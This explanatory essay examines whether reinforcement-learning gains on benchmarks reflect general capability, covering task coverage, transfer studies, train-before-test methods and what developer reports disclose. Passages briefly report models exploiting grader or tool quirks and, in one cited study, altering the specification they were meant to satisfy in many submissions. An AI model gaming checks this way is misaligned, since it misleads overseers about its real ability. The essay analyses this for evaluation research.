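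"Distribution shift" can mean a change in the training tasks or in the model's outputs. The mix of training tasks shifts toward a benchmark when, for example, a developer adds bug-fixing tasks because a prominent benchmark consists of them. The outputs shift when training makes the model more likely to give solutions it could already produce, which is the sharpening described earlier.

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how much training changed a model's outputs. The researchers trained copies of a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, one by reinforcement learning and others by imitating a stronger model's solutions. On MATH500, the KL divergence from the starting model was 0.084 after reinforcement learning and 0.372 after one form of imitation. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, the figures were 0.019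 and 0.283.

Reinforcement learning therefore changed the outputs much less. But doubts about general capability mostly concern the training tasks, and the size of the change in outputs doesn't show how closely those tasks resemble either benchmark. A training set could match a benchmark almost perfectly and still barely change the model's outputs.

### The coverage argument

The argument that a benchmark overstates general improvement has four steps:

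1. The training set covers some types of task much more than others.
2. The model improves most on the covered types.
3. Those types make up a larger share of the benchmark than of the work people want done.
4. The benchmark score therefore rises by more than performance on that work.

Suppose a model solves 30% of tasks of every type before training. Afterwards it solves 60% of the covered types and 32% of the others. The rise in the score depends on the share s of covered tasks:

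Rise = s × (rise on covered tasks) + (1 − s) × (rise on other tasks)

| | Share of covered tasks | Before | After | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 70% | 30% | 51.6% | 21.6 points |
| A company's own work | 10% | 30% | 34.8% | 4.8 points |

The model and the training are the same in both rows. The gain on the benchmark is 16.8 points larger than the gain on the company's work, which is the difference in coverage (60 percentage points) multiplied by the difference in improvement (28 points). If the model improved equally on all types, or if the benchmark had the same mix as the company's work, the two gains would be equal.

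The example also shows that the size of a "general improvement" depends on the mix of tasks. A company with different work would see a different rise from the same model, so anyone who says that a benchmark overstates progress needs to say which mix they mean.

### Whether developers build training tasks to resemble benchmarks

Training sets and benchmarks would probably contain similar types of task even if nobody intended it, because RLVR needs tasks that a program can check and benchmark designers prefer such tasks too. Barber and Denain report that mathematics and code are the most plentiful training environments. One of their interviewees pointed out that unit tests don't capture the quality of software design decisions, so neither training nor a benchmark that relies on such tests would reward good design.

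Some training tasks also appear to be deliberately matched to benchmarks. Barber and Denain describe bug-fixing tasks in the style of SWE-bench Verified. The company Prime Intellect offers bounties for new environments, including some based on prominent benchmarks. Some startups supply both training environments and benchmarks, although an employee of one estimated that requests for training environments were 10 to 20 times as common as requests for benchmarks. The interviewees also describe a move toward more realistic work, such as coding environments with issue trackers and other tools software engineers use.

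For example, Surge AI, which sells training environments, calls one of its collections "Enterprise Agents: Toolathlon", after a public benchmark of long tasks that use several software tools. The company says the benchmark's tasks are not in the collection.

Developers also use benchmarks to choose data for pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that scores a sample of documents by their similarity to benchmark examples, then trains a classifier to predict scores for the rest. The top-ranked documents had only moderate similarity to the examples, around 0.5, so the method doesn't require copies of the benchmark.

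*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) defines "training on the test task" as any practice that uses knowledge of an evaluation's tasks during training. The paper distinguishes this from training on the test data, which is widely regarded as cheating. Its examples include StableLM 2, whose developers rewrote some of the pretraining data to look more like question answering, and Gemma and Llama 3, whose developers chose the data mix partly by its effect on benchmark scores.

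A training set could pass a contamination check even if every task in it were of a type found in the benchmark. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), for instance, describes a check that compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 benchmark tasks to find copies and close paraphrases.

Developers have a reason to prepare for benchmarks if their competitors do. *Leaderboard Incentives*, an ICML 2026 paper, models this as a game in which each developer can spend resources on raising its score without improving the model's underlying quality. Under current rules the game has no Nash equilibrium, which means that whatever strategies the developers choose, at least one could do better by changing only its own. This result comes from a mathematical model, not from measurements of what companies do.

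The public evidence therefore supports the first step of the argument, at least for mathematics and code. It is much weaker on how closely leading companies match their training tasks to particular benchmarks. These companies seldom publish their training tasks, so outsiders can't calculate how much of a benchmark the training covers.

### How far gains in mathematics spread

The second step, that models improve most on covered types, is easier to test. Huan and colleagues took more than 20 open models that do well in mathematics and evaluated them on twelve benchmarks. The benchmarks fell into three groups: mathematics, other kinds of reasoning (such as science questions, programming and planning), and tasks that need little reasoning (such as answering questions in a conversation).

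They measured the spread of gains with a Transferability Index:

Relative gain = (score after training − score before) / score before

Transferability Index = 100 × (average relative gain in another group) / (average relative gain in mathematics)

Most of the models that had improved in mathematics failed to transfer those gains to other domains. Models trained by reinforcement learning had higher indices than models trained by imitation, but the models also differed in size, data and starting point. The researchers therefore ran the controlled comparison on Qwen3-14B-Base, using the same set of about 47,000 mathematics problems for each method. For imitation, the solutions came from a 32-billion-parameter model, either with or without its extended "thinking" mode. These are the average scores, calculated from the results on each benchmark:

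| | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Other reasoning without ACPBench | Little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.7% | 30.2% | 36.6% | 45.7% |
| Imitation, with thinking | 49.8% | 45.3% | 37.5% | 21.1% |
| Imitation, without thinking | 32.2% | 44.1% | 35.7% | 29.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8% | 51.0% | 46.2% | 53.2% |

The paper prints 60.0% for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores average 51.0%.

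ACPBench, a planning benchmark, should be considered separately because its score rose from 10.7% to between 65% and 69% under all three methods. Such a large rise under every method suggests that the base model often failed to answer in the expected form. Imitation hardly improved the other reasoning scores, while reinforcement learning raised them by 9.5 points, about a third of the 26-point rise in mathematics. The largest of these gains were 15 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 11 points on a programming benchmark.

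A single benchmark or a small gain in mathematics can change the index greatly. For reinforcement learning, the index on other reasoning is about 84 when recalculated from the published scores (the paper prints 79.6), but only about 15 without ACPBench. Imitation without thinking has by far the highest index, 741.5, because its average relative gain in mathematics was small and the formula divides by that gain. The changes in points are more reliable, although they also depend on the starting scores.

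The later ICLR 2026 version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* instead attributes the transfer to on-policy training, in which the model learns from its own attempts. It reports that on-policy training produces transfer whether the training signal comes from reinforcement learning or supervised learning. The difference between methods in the table may therefore come from whose solutions the model learned from.

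The results support a moderate version of the second step. Training only on mathematics improved other kinds of reasoning, but less than it improved mathematics. Similarly, an environment developer told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to create but don't transfer as well to other abilities.

### Gains at increasing distance from the training tasks

Surge AI's results follow the same pattern for office work and software tools. The company trained a 122-billion-parameter model on its Toolathlon collection, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. The model's score rose by 17.3 points on held-out tasks from the collection and by 9.6 points on the public Toolathlon benchmark. It rose by 5.3 points on τ²-Bench and 3.5 points on BFCL-V4, two other tool-use benchmarks.

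The held-out gain is almost twice the gain on the most similar outside benchmark and five times the gain on BFCL-V4. Differences in starting scores could explain some of this gap. Surge AI emphasises that all three outside scores rose, which is evidence of transfer, though the company has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

Some of what the model learned would help with many kinds of work. In one held-out task, it had to read four reports and write a file listing changes to a library catalogue. The base model and the version trained only by imitation gathered the right evidence but never produced the file. After reinforcement learning, the model wrote the file and checked its contents. It also began making several independent tool calls at once, which the reward didn't explicitly encourage.

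Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, tested the effect of distance with a deliberately narrow training set. They started with 44,785 problems, represented each one by an embedding, and sorted them into three clusters. They then trained two models on the 2,000 problems nearest the centre of one cluster and tested them on five groups of 80 other problems, at increasing distances from the training set. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

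| | Closest | Second | Third | Fourth | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +2.25 | +1.25 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −3.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +7.25 | +6.50 | +5.00 | +1.25 | −2.50 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that training on a narrow distribution can harm performance elsewhere. Their evidence is stronger for a decline with distance than for harm. If the change varies between problems with a standard deviation of 0.25, each figure has a standard error of about 2.8 points, so the losses in the farthest group could be due to chance. The drop from the closest group to the farthest is about 2.5 standard errors for the larger model and 1.5 for the smaller one. The researchers grouped the problems by distance alone, so the groups may also differ in difficulty.

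This result seems to conflict with Duan's finding that similarity to the training data barely predicted which mathematics problems improved. But Duan combined several broad training sets and compared problems by their wording, whereas Chen and colleagues used one narrow set and compared problems by their embeddings. Similarity may matter more when the training set leaves out most of the subject.

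### Why a held-out split can't settle the question

A held-out split has the same mix of task types as the training set. In the earlier example, a held-out split of covered tasks would rise by 30 points whether the other types rose by 2 points or 30. Surge AI makes the same point about simulated software, where the held-out tasks share the tools, graders and task templates used in training. A model that has learned to exploit quirks of those tools or graders can also exploit them on the held-out tasks.

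Chen and colleagues tried to measure how little a held-out split reveals. They trained one copy of a model on a benchmark's training problems and another, called the oracle, on its test problems. They then evaluated both on the test problems and calculated the Oracle Performance Gap (OPG):

OPG = (oracle's score − ordinary copy's score) / oracle's score

They used GRPO to train versions of Qwen2.5 with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The results for the larger model were:

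| Benchmark | Before training | Trained on training problems | Trained on test problems | OPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.8% | 74.0% | 74.0% | −0.05% |
| GSM8K | 88.4% | 91.7% | 91.9% | 0.16% |
| DeepScaler | 35.7% | 42.4% | 42.6% | 0.66% |
| HeadQA | 52.2% | 75.2% | 75.6% | 0.53% |

DeepScaler contains competition mathematics problems, and HeadQA contains questions from Spanish medical examinations. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the gap ranged from −0.77% to 1.07%. It stayed below 1.6% with another algorithm, a Llama model, three other subjects, and different training and sampling settings.

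Chen and colleagues interpret a gap near zero as a fault in the benchmark. If training on the test problems gives no advantage, they argue, keeping those problems out of training no longer makes them a useful test. They expect a demanding benchmark to show a large gap.

A gap near zero could also have the more favourable explanation that the model learned a perfectly general method from the training problems, since such a model would match the oracle too. The OPG can't distinguish this case from one where the benchmark's training and test problems are so alike that narrow learning is enough.

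The gap can also be small because training had little effect. On MATH, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 62.2% before training and only 64.6% after training on the test problems. HeadQA is more informative because the larger model gained about 23 points there, almost all of it without practice on the test questions. With only a tenth of the training questions, it still gained about 21 points. This suggests that it needed few examples to learn something common to the whole benchmark, such as how to approach or format the answers.

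For comparison, the researchers trained the same models by imitation and found gaps of 4.66% to 36.04%. But this training often made the models worse. On MATH, the larger model fell from 68.8% to 42.0% after training on worked solutions to the training problems, and to 64.2% after training on the test problems. The large gap is therefore a difference between two models that both scored lower than before training, so it is a poor standard for judging reinforcement learning.

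### Difficulty and changed rules

Chen and colleagues also looked for weaknesses that an average score would hide. They used another language model to sort MATH problems into five levels of difficulty and trained a separate copy of each model on each level. The five copies of the larger model had nearly the same average accuracy, between 78.6% and 80.1%. But on the hardest problems, the copy trained at that level scored 64.0%, about nine points above the average of the other four.

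Those scores came from the training problems, so the specialist had practised on the problems it answered best. On new problems from the hardest level, a copy trained on that level scored 52.5%, the copy trained on the fourth level scored 55.0%, and the untrained model scored 50.0%. The nine-point advantage mostly reflects familiarity with particular problems.

Results on the new problems provide some evidence that training on hard problems transfers better than training on easy ones. The 3-billion-parameter model averaged 78.5% after training on either of the two hardest levels, compared with 72.0% after training on either of the two easiest and 69.0% without training. For the larger model, the differences were only two or three points. The researchers chose each copy's checkpoint by its score on the same test problems, which probably somewhat inflates all the gains over the untrained models.

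Another test used Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite math problems to include an explicit false rule, such as doing addition and subtraction before multiplication and division. Under that rule, 3 × 0 − 2 equals −6. In one example, a trained model ignored the instruction and used the ordinary order. The smaller model's accuracy fell from 64.2% on the standard problems to 36.0% on the changed ones, and the larger model's fell from 74.8% to 41.2%.

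Three doctoral students checked 50 of the changed problems and judged about 95% of them solvable, so impossible problems can't explain most of the drop. The models have trouble applying an unfamiliar rule. But Chen and colleagues don't report how the models did on the same problems before reinforcement learning, so we can't tell whether the training caused this weakness, reduced it or left it unchanged.

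### Giving every model the same preparation

If developers prepare their models for a benchmark to different degrees, the ranking partly reflects that preparation. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose giving every model the same additional training on the task before testing it. They compare this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage and the organisers left everyone free to train that way.

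Researchers tested 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. At equal pretraining compute, models trained after November 2023 beat older ones by an average of 7 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and 19 points on GSM8K, a test of grade-school math. The researchers then trained all the models on the same material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 math examples for GSM8K. The gaps fell to about half a point on each benchmark and were no longer statistically significant.

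To check the explanation, they took only older models and gave some of them this extra training. Those models then led the others by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, similar to the newer models' leads. When they then trained both groups on the same task data, the leads almost vanished.

Changing the question format gave more direct evidence. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, evaluators usually check which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models scored almost no higher than older ones this way. When the researchers listed the answers as lettered options, the newer models led by 11 to 12 points. Memorised answers are an unlikely explanation for this lead, because the questions were the same. The newer models were mainly better at handling multiple-choice questions.

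The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because training on 600,000 mathematics examples may teach older models both mathematics and how to take the test. The gap disappeared, so extra training can supply what the older models lacked, but some of that may have been real ability.

This study concerned pretraining. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, applied the idea to reasoning models, including several trained by RLVR. Their preparation has two stages:

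1. The model practises on one problem with a known answer, using reinforcement learning, to learn the format.
2. It practises on the benchmark's questions without their answers, and earns reward when its answer matches the most common one among its own attempts.

The first stage is essential on unfamiliar tasks. When the researchers left it out on a set of medical cases, one model learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses, because the reward measured only agreement with the model's own majority answer.

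In published results, models derived from Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored an average of 27 points higher than their base model. When Wang and Heckel gave the base model and the derived models the same preparation, the average lead almost disappeared, and the base model beat several of the trained ones. They conclude that many reported gains from RLVR and imitation reflect familiarity with the task, with little difference in reasoning ability. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on a much stronger model's solutions, kept its lead.

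The experiment does not fully support that conclusion, because the preparation is itself reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. If a base model catches up after this preparation, the earlier training may have taught only format and familiar habits. It is also possible that reinforcement learning teaches useful mathematical skills so quickly that a second short course gives the same benefit. Testing the models on tasks unlike the benchmark, before and after the preparation, would help separate these explanations.

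The comparison has other weaknesses. The initial scores came from earlier papers and the later ones from Wang and Heckel's own evaluation, which limited answers to 3,072 tokens and may have penalised models with longer reasoning. Training on the benchmark's questions might also have inflated the scores. To check this, the researchers trained models on half of MATH500 and tested them on both halves. The scores were nearly the same, which is evidence against memorisation of individual questions but does not rule out specialisation in that benchmark.

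### Replies to the coverage argument

One reply is that training often improves tasks it doesn't cover. Huan and colleagues' mathematics training raised programming and science scores, and training on Tmax's terminal tasks was followed by large gains in competition mathematics. If the other types in the earlier example rose from 30% to 50% instead of to 32%, the company's work would improve by 21 points and the benchmark by 27. The benchmark would still overstate the gain, but by only 6 points.

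*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) provides broader evidence that a model strong in one ability tends to be strong in others. It ranks 61 models on 24 benchmarks and compares the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The average τ was 0.52 for the models as released and 0.76 after training each model on the benchmark's training set. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks therefore put a given pair of models in the same order 76% of the time before this training and 88% after it.

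After this preparation, a single factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores. This suggests that much of the disagreement between benchmarks comes from differences in preparation, and that a common ability contributes to scores across benchmarks. But the models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, so the common factor may largely reflect their size and the amount of pretraining. The study doesn't show that reinforcement learning on one type of task raises this factor.

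Another reply is that training on enough types of task may amount to general capability. A person who has practised every part of a job can do it, whether or not the skills carry over to other work. If developers extended training until it covered 60% of the company's work, the company would gain 18.8 points, close to the benchmark's gain of 21.6. Barber and Denain's interviewees expect rapid growth in environments for office tasks such as filing expense reports and updating customer records, which would widen the range of work that training covers.

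The strength of this reply depends on what work the tasks still leave out. Developers can most easily add tasks with clear outcomes, but much valuable work has no clear outcome. A model could therefore improve on dozens of office benchmarks while making little progress in judging whether a project is worth doing. This gap would also be hard to detect, because a benchmark for that kind of judgement would need a reliable way to grade it.

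Finally, a narrow gain is useful to someone whose work consists of the covered tasks. The model in the example now solves 60% of those tasks instead of 30%, and it doesn't matter to that person that other tasks barely improved. Even learning to produce the required output can be valuable, as the library catalogue shows, because an agent that gathers all the right evidence but never writes the file hasn't done the job.

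## How solve-rate evidence is reported and how to read it

Most of the checks described so far need results for individual tasks, but published reports usually condense these into a curve, a table of counts or a single percentage. Each form can hide a change that another would show.

### Five ways to report the same results

Suppose an evaluator follows six tasks through a training run, with 32 attempts per task at each of three checkpoints. These are the numbers of successes:

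| Task | Start | Step 100 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28 | 31 | 32 |
| B | 16 | 26 | 31 |
| C | 8 | 20 | 29 |
| D | 2 | 9 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| F | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The average curve for this run rises from 28% to 45% to 54%. It shows the overall trend but not that the model stopped solving task D.

Curves by difficulty band show more. If A and B are easy tasks, C and D medium, and E and F hard, the easy band goes from 69% to 89% to 98%, the medium band from 16% to 45% to 45%, and the hard band from 0% to 2% to 19%. These curves show that the hard tasks improved late. But the medium band looks unchanged after step 100, even though C was still improving and D collapsed.

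A heatmap colours the table above by solve rate, with one row per task and one column per checkpoint. It shows when each task's solve rate changed and whether the change lasted. Noukhovitch used one for the AIME questions in the Olmo 3.1 run. The colours can make solve rates look more precise than they are, since an estimate from 32 attempts at a task with a solve rate of 0.5 has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Sorting the rows by final solve rate can also mislead, because even random results then form a smooth gradient in the last column.

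A two-by-two count compares only two checkpoints. If a task counts as solved after one success, tasks A, B and C stay solved, E is newly solved, D is lost and F stays unsolved. The model solves four tasks at the start and four at the end, although its average score nearly doubled. The count shows losses, such as the one reported alongside 33 gains in *AUXSPEC*, but misses the large improvements on B and C.

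The scoring rule can also force one cell of such a table to be zero. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write programs together with proofs that a computer can check. A second model, trained only on proofs, rewrites the proof in each submission. The program passed only with the second model's help in 165 of 1,589 held-out attempts. It never passed only without that help, because the scoring keeps the better of the two versions. The attempts come from repeated evaluations of 124 tasks, so the 165 successes cover far fewer than 165 different tasks.

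The last form is a running count of tasks solved from a hard pool. The evaluator starts with the unsolved tasks, here E and F, and counts each one from the first time the model solves it. F joins the count at step 100 and E at step 200, so the evaluator would report the whole pool as solved. Yet at step 200 the model fails all 32 attempts at F. A running count can't fall, so lucky successes push it up even if the model never improves.

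### The DeepSearch count

*DeepSearch* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) reports a running count that is easy to misread. Its method adds tree search to reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The model writes a solution in pieces of up to 256 tokens and proposes eight continuations for each piece. The program tracks which branches lead to correct answers and chooses which unfinished branch to extend next. On a sample of very hard problems, the average search extended branches about 190 times, giving the model many more chances than a few ordinary attempts would.

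The hard pool began with 13,658 problems from DeepMath-103K, a collection of about 103,000. When the search solves a problem that the model still fails in ordinary attempts, the program stores, or caches, the solution and reuses it in training. The paper gives the number of cached and unsolved problems in each round and the cached share of their total. The last column below uses the original pool instead:

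| Round | Cached | Unsolved | Total | Cached share of total | Cached share of original pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 13,658 | 13,658 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 765 | 12,893 | 13,658 | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| 3 | 1,452 | 9,423 | 10,875 | 13.4% | 10.6% |
| 4 | 2,243 | 7,423 | 9,666 | 23.2% | 16.4% |
| 5 | 2,894 | 5,829 | 8,723 | 33.2% | 21.2% |

Wu and colleagues write that a third of the hard subset has a cached solution by round five. This counts only the 8,723 problems still in the pool and excludes the 4,935 that have left it. As a share of all 13,658 problems, the figure is 21.2%.

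The paper doesn't explain why the total falls, but its filtering rule may be the reason. After each round, the updated model makes four ordinary attempts at every remaining problem, and only problems with a success rate below 25% stay in the pool, so a single success removes a problem. The rule doesn't account for the total staying the same between the first two rounds, since filtering so many problems would almost certainly have removed some.

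If the filter is the reason, the problems the model learned to solve by itself are among those it removed. The cached problems are those the search solved but the model still failed in all four ordinary attempts. Their number would probably rise even if training had no effect, because each round gives the search another chance at the unsolved problems.

Problems can also leave the pool by luck. If the model's solve rate on a problem stays at 5%, the problem has a 19% chance of leaving each time the filter runs and a 46% chance of leaving within three runs. The initial selection adds to this effect, again through regression to the mean. A problem that the model solves 20% of the time has a 41% chance of failing all four attempts and entering the pool. If it enters, it has a 59% chance of leaving at the next filtering.

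The table therefore divides the original pool into three parts. By round five, 21.2% of the problems had a cached solution from the search but remained unsolved in the model's ordinary attempts, 36.1% had left the pool, and 42.7% had no cached solution. This division is uncertain because the paper's formulas never remove a solution from the cache. If the cached column includes problems that have left the pool, the 21.2% figure is too high and the 36.1% figure too low. The researchers could measure learning by having the starting and final models make new ordinary attempts at all 13,658 problems.

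A separate comparison provides better evidence for the method. The model's average over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 61.70% to 62.95% with tree search. Ordinary reinforcement learning reached 61.78% with almost the same computing time (326 GPU-hours, compared with 330 for tree search). The difference between the two methods is only 1.2 points and the averages have no error bars, but both runs started from the same model.

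### What developers disclose

Ai2's Olmo 3 report lists the sources of about 105,000 prompts for reinforcement learning, with the number from each. To remove easy prompts, Ai2 ran the 7-billion-parameter model eight times on each one before reinforcement learning and dropped those it solved more than 62.5% of the time (six or more successes). Ai2 reused the filtered set for the 32-billion-parameter model to save time and computation, so the filter reflects difficulty for the smaller model only.

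With the list of sources, a reader can compare the gains with the training mix. These are the larger model's scores before reinforcement learning and after 750 and 2,300 steps:

| Benchmark | Related training prompts | Before | 750 steps | 2,300 steps | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench (following instructions) | 30,186 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 | +33.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | the same 30,186 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 | +13.2 |
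| OMEGA (mathematics) | 15,000 | 45.2 | 50.6 | 53.4 | +8.2 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 7,129 exam questions | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 | +1.2 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | the same 7,129 | 57.6 | 58.1 | 56.7 | −0.9 |
| PopQA (recall of facts) | none listed | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 | −6.1 |

The instruction-following prompts use constraints from IFEval and from IFBench's training set, and the OMEGA prompts come from OMEGA's training set. The model improved most on the benchmarks closest to its training tasks, as we would expect from the coverage argument. The comparison is rough, because the starting scores differ and practice at reasoning may not help much with recalling facts.

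Ai2 also describes its contamination filter, which looks for training examples that contain at least half of a benchmark task's 8-grams. Outsiders could find the ZebraLogic copies that the filter missed because Ai2 had released the training data.

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model built from Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters. The report divides the training tasks by category but gives no distribution of their solve rates in the main text. Later in training, Cursor sampled harder tasks more often, judging difficulty by signs such as the number of turns and the amount of reasoning in each attempt. These signs are imperfect because a long task can be easy. Cursor never trains on the same prompt twice, so its training records contain only one group of attempts per task. Cursor would need separate evaluations to track how a task's solve rate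 changes during training.

The report shows that average and best-of-K performance (the best result from K attempts) both rose on held-out tasks and on CursorBench, the company's private benchmark. Cursor takes this as a sign that the model can reach more correct solutions, rather than just giving the ones it already had more often. But as with *KARL*, best-of-K at small K could also rise because the model became more reliable at tasks it could already solve.

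The overall gain depends on the benchmark and on who measured the baseline. In Cursor's tests, Composer 2 scored 61.3% on CursorBench, compared with 36.0% for Kimi K2.5. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Cursor measured 73.7% for Composer 2 and 65.1% for Kimi K2.5, a gain of 8.6 points. Kimi's developer reports 73.0% for Kimi K2.5, which would reduce the gain to 0.7 points. These comparisons also include the effect of further pretraining, so they don't measure reinforcement learning alone.

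Cursor says CursorBench avoids contamination because its tasks come from the company's own coding sessions and not from public code. That makes copies in scraped data unlikely, but Cursor also built its training environments to resemble real Cursor sessions, so training and benchmark tasks may be very similar in type. The main text does not report how much they overlap or give results for individual tasks.

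Even the categories of training tasks are secret for some of the strongest commercial models. *Behold Mythos!*, a June 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, lists the training data and methods of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as undisclosed.

Anthropic checked the earlier Claude Mythos Preview for memorised SWE-bench answers, according to *Benchmark Contamination*, a page of notes on that model's system card. An automated auditor compared each of the model's patches with the reference patch and rated it for memorisation from 0 to 1. Such an auditor wouldn't detect that a model had practised on thousands of similar tasks. It may also mistake an ordinary correct fix for a memorised one, because many of the fixes are short. Cursor puts the median at 7 to 10 changed lines for SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Multilingual.

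### What a report needs

A reader can test a claim about newly solved tasks if the report includes the following:

| Item | What to report | Error it helps to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per task | The number at each checkpoint, with sampling settings and length limits | Treating a few failures as inability |
| Threshold | The rule for "solved", chosen before seeing the results | Choosing the rule that gives the best count |
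| Fresh baseline | New attempts by the starting model at any tasks selected by their results | Regression to the mean |
| Gains and losses | All four outcomes for the same set of tasks | Hidden forgetting |
| Reference model | The model that defines difficulty, for training and benchmark tasks alike | Comparing unrelated difficulty labels |
| Verifier audit | Rates of false acceptance and false rejection at both checkpoints | Mistaking exploited graders for ability |
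| Checkpoint rule | How the developers chose the checkpoint, and on which tasks | Reporting a lucky peak |
| Uncertainty | Intervals that cover the choice of tasks and repeated training runs | Treating noise as a gain |
| Comparison run | A run with the same start and computation but without the method or data in question | Crediting the wrong cause |

Ma and colleagues report several of these items. They evaluated their models on the held-out tasks every five steps, with one attempt per task, and reported the checkpoint with the highest score on those same tasks. This method favours checkpoints that scored well by luck. If a model's true score never changes but its measured score varies with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest of 30 independent evaluations will overstate the true score by about 4 points on average. On one set of proof-repair tasks, their models with 4 to 14 billion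 parameters peaked at 1.7% to 3.4% and ended at 0%. Choosing the checkpoint on one half of the held-out tasks and reporting its score on the other half would remove the bias.

Readers can also check reported scores against the stated number of tasks. According to the paper, SWE-Proof, a benchmark based on real software issues, has held-out sets of 58 proof-repair tasks and 109 code-writing tasks. With one attempt per task, the 35-billion-parameter model's starting proof-repair score of 3.1% is impossible on 58 tasks, because one success would be 1.7% and two would be 3.4%. The score does fit one success out of 32. The model's code-writing scores of 56.3% before training and 87.5% after training without the second model are likewise impossible on 109 tasks but fit 32.

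If the true number of tasks is 32, the second model's advantage on code writing (100% against 87.5%) comes from four tasks. If gains and losses were equally likely, all four would favor the same model one time in eight. The much larger rise from 56.3% to 100% would still be hard to explain by luck.

Ma and colleagues also audited submissions for cheating. Before training, the models changed the specification they were supposed to satisfy in roughly 10% to 45% of submissions on another benchmark, DafnyBench, depending on model size. That rate fell close to zero for the largest model. Without the audit, some of the early cheating might have counted as success, making the starting score too high and the gain too small.

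A comparison run with a simple pass-or-fail reward helps explain the gain. On DafnyBench code writing, the largest model rose from 66.1% to 93.5% with a reward that gives partial credit for incomplete proofs, but only to 71.0% with the pass-or-fail reward. Both runs used the same rule for choosing a checkpoint, so most of the bias from that choice should cancel. On proof repair, the two rewards gave 76.7% and 75.2%, a difference of two tasks out of 129. With one run per reward, the researchers can't tell how much of either difference would recur in new runs.

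Error estimates may cover only one source of variation. Ai2 evaluated 14 models three times each and found an average standard deviation of about 0.5 points on the 2024 AIME, with 32 attempts per question. This measures how much the score changes when the same model is evaluated again on the same exam, but not how much it would change with a different exam or another training run. If solve rates vary between questions with a standard deviation of 0.35, the standard error from the choice of 30 questions is about 6 points.

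### Cost, secrecy and leaks

Detailed tracking takes a lot of computation. Following 500 tasks at ten checkpoints with 32 attempts each requires 160,000 attempts, about as many as 39 training steps use at Mellum 2's batch size. Ai2 used 10% to 20% of its computation for evaluation while developing its 7-billion-parameter model. An evaluator can reduce the number of attempts by testing fewer checkpoints, or by making a few attempts at every task and adding more where the results seem to have changed. In the second case, the final estimate should use only the added attempts, as with a fresh baseline.

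Comparison runs take more compute. Each main run by Ma and colleagues with the 35-billion-parameter model took about a week on 32 GPUs. Developers can make the comparison on a smaller model, as Cursor did to test its pretraining. Cursor gave three copies of a 30-billion-parameter model different amounts of pretraining, then trained them with the same reinforcement learning. The copies with lower prediction error before reinforcement learning earned higher rewards, but results at this scale may not hold for a trillion-parameter model.

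Training tasks are valuable to competitors, so many companies won't publish them. They could still publish the distribution of a named reference model's solve rates for each type of training task. A reader could then run the same model on a public benchmark and compare the benchmark's difficulty with that of the training set.

Test tasks can enter future training data once they are public. A developer can instead keep them private and release a file that lists, for each task, a random identifier, the task's type, and the number of attempts and successes at every checkpoint. From that file, anyone could calculate the average, the difficulty bands, all four outcomes and the uncertainty over tasks. This works only if the identifiers stay the same between checkpoints and the file includes every task, even those on which the model got worse.

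Such a file can't show whether the verifiers are sound or how closely the tasks resemble the training set. An outside auditor with confidential access could check both. Developers could also publish test tasks after retiring them. Cursor, for example, regularly updates CursorBench, so it could release older versions. But the typical task in the third version is more than twice as large as in the first, so readers could learn only a limited amount about the current tasks from an audit of the old ones.
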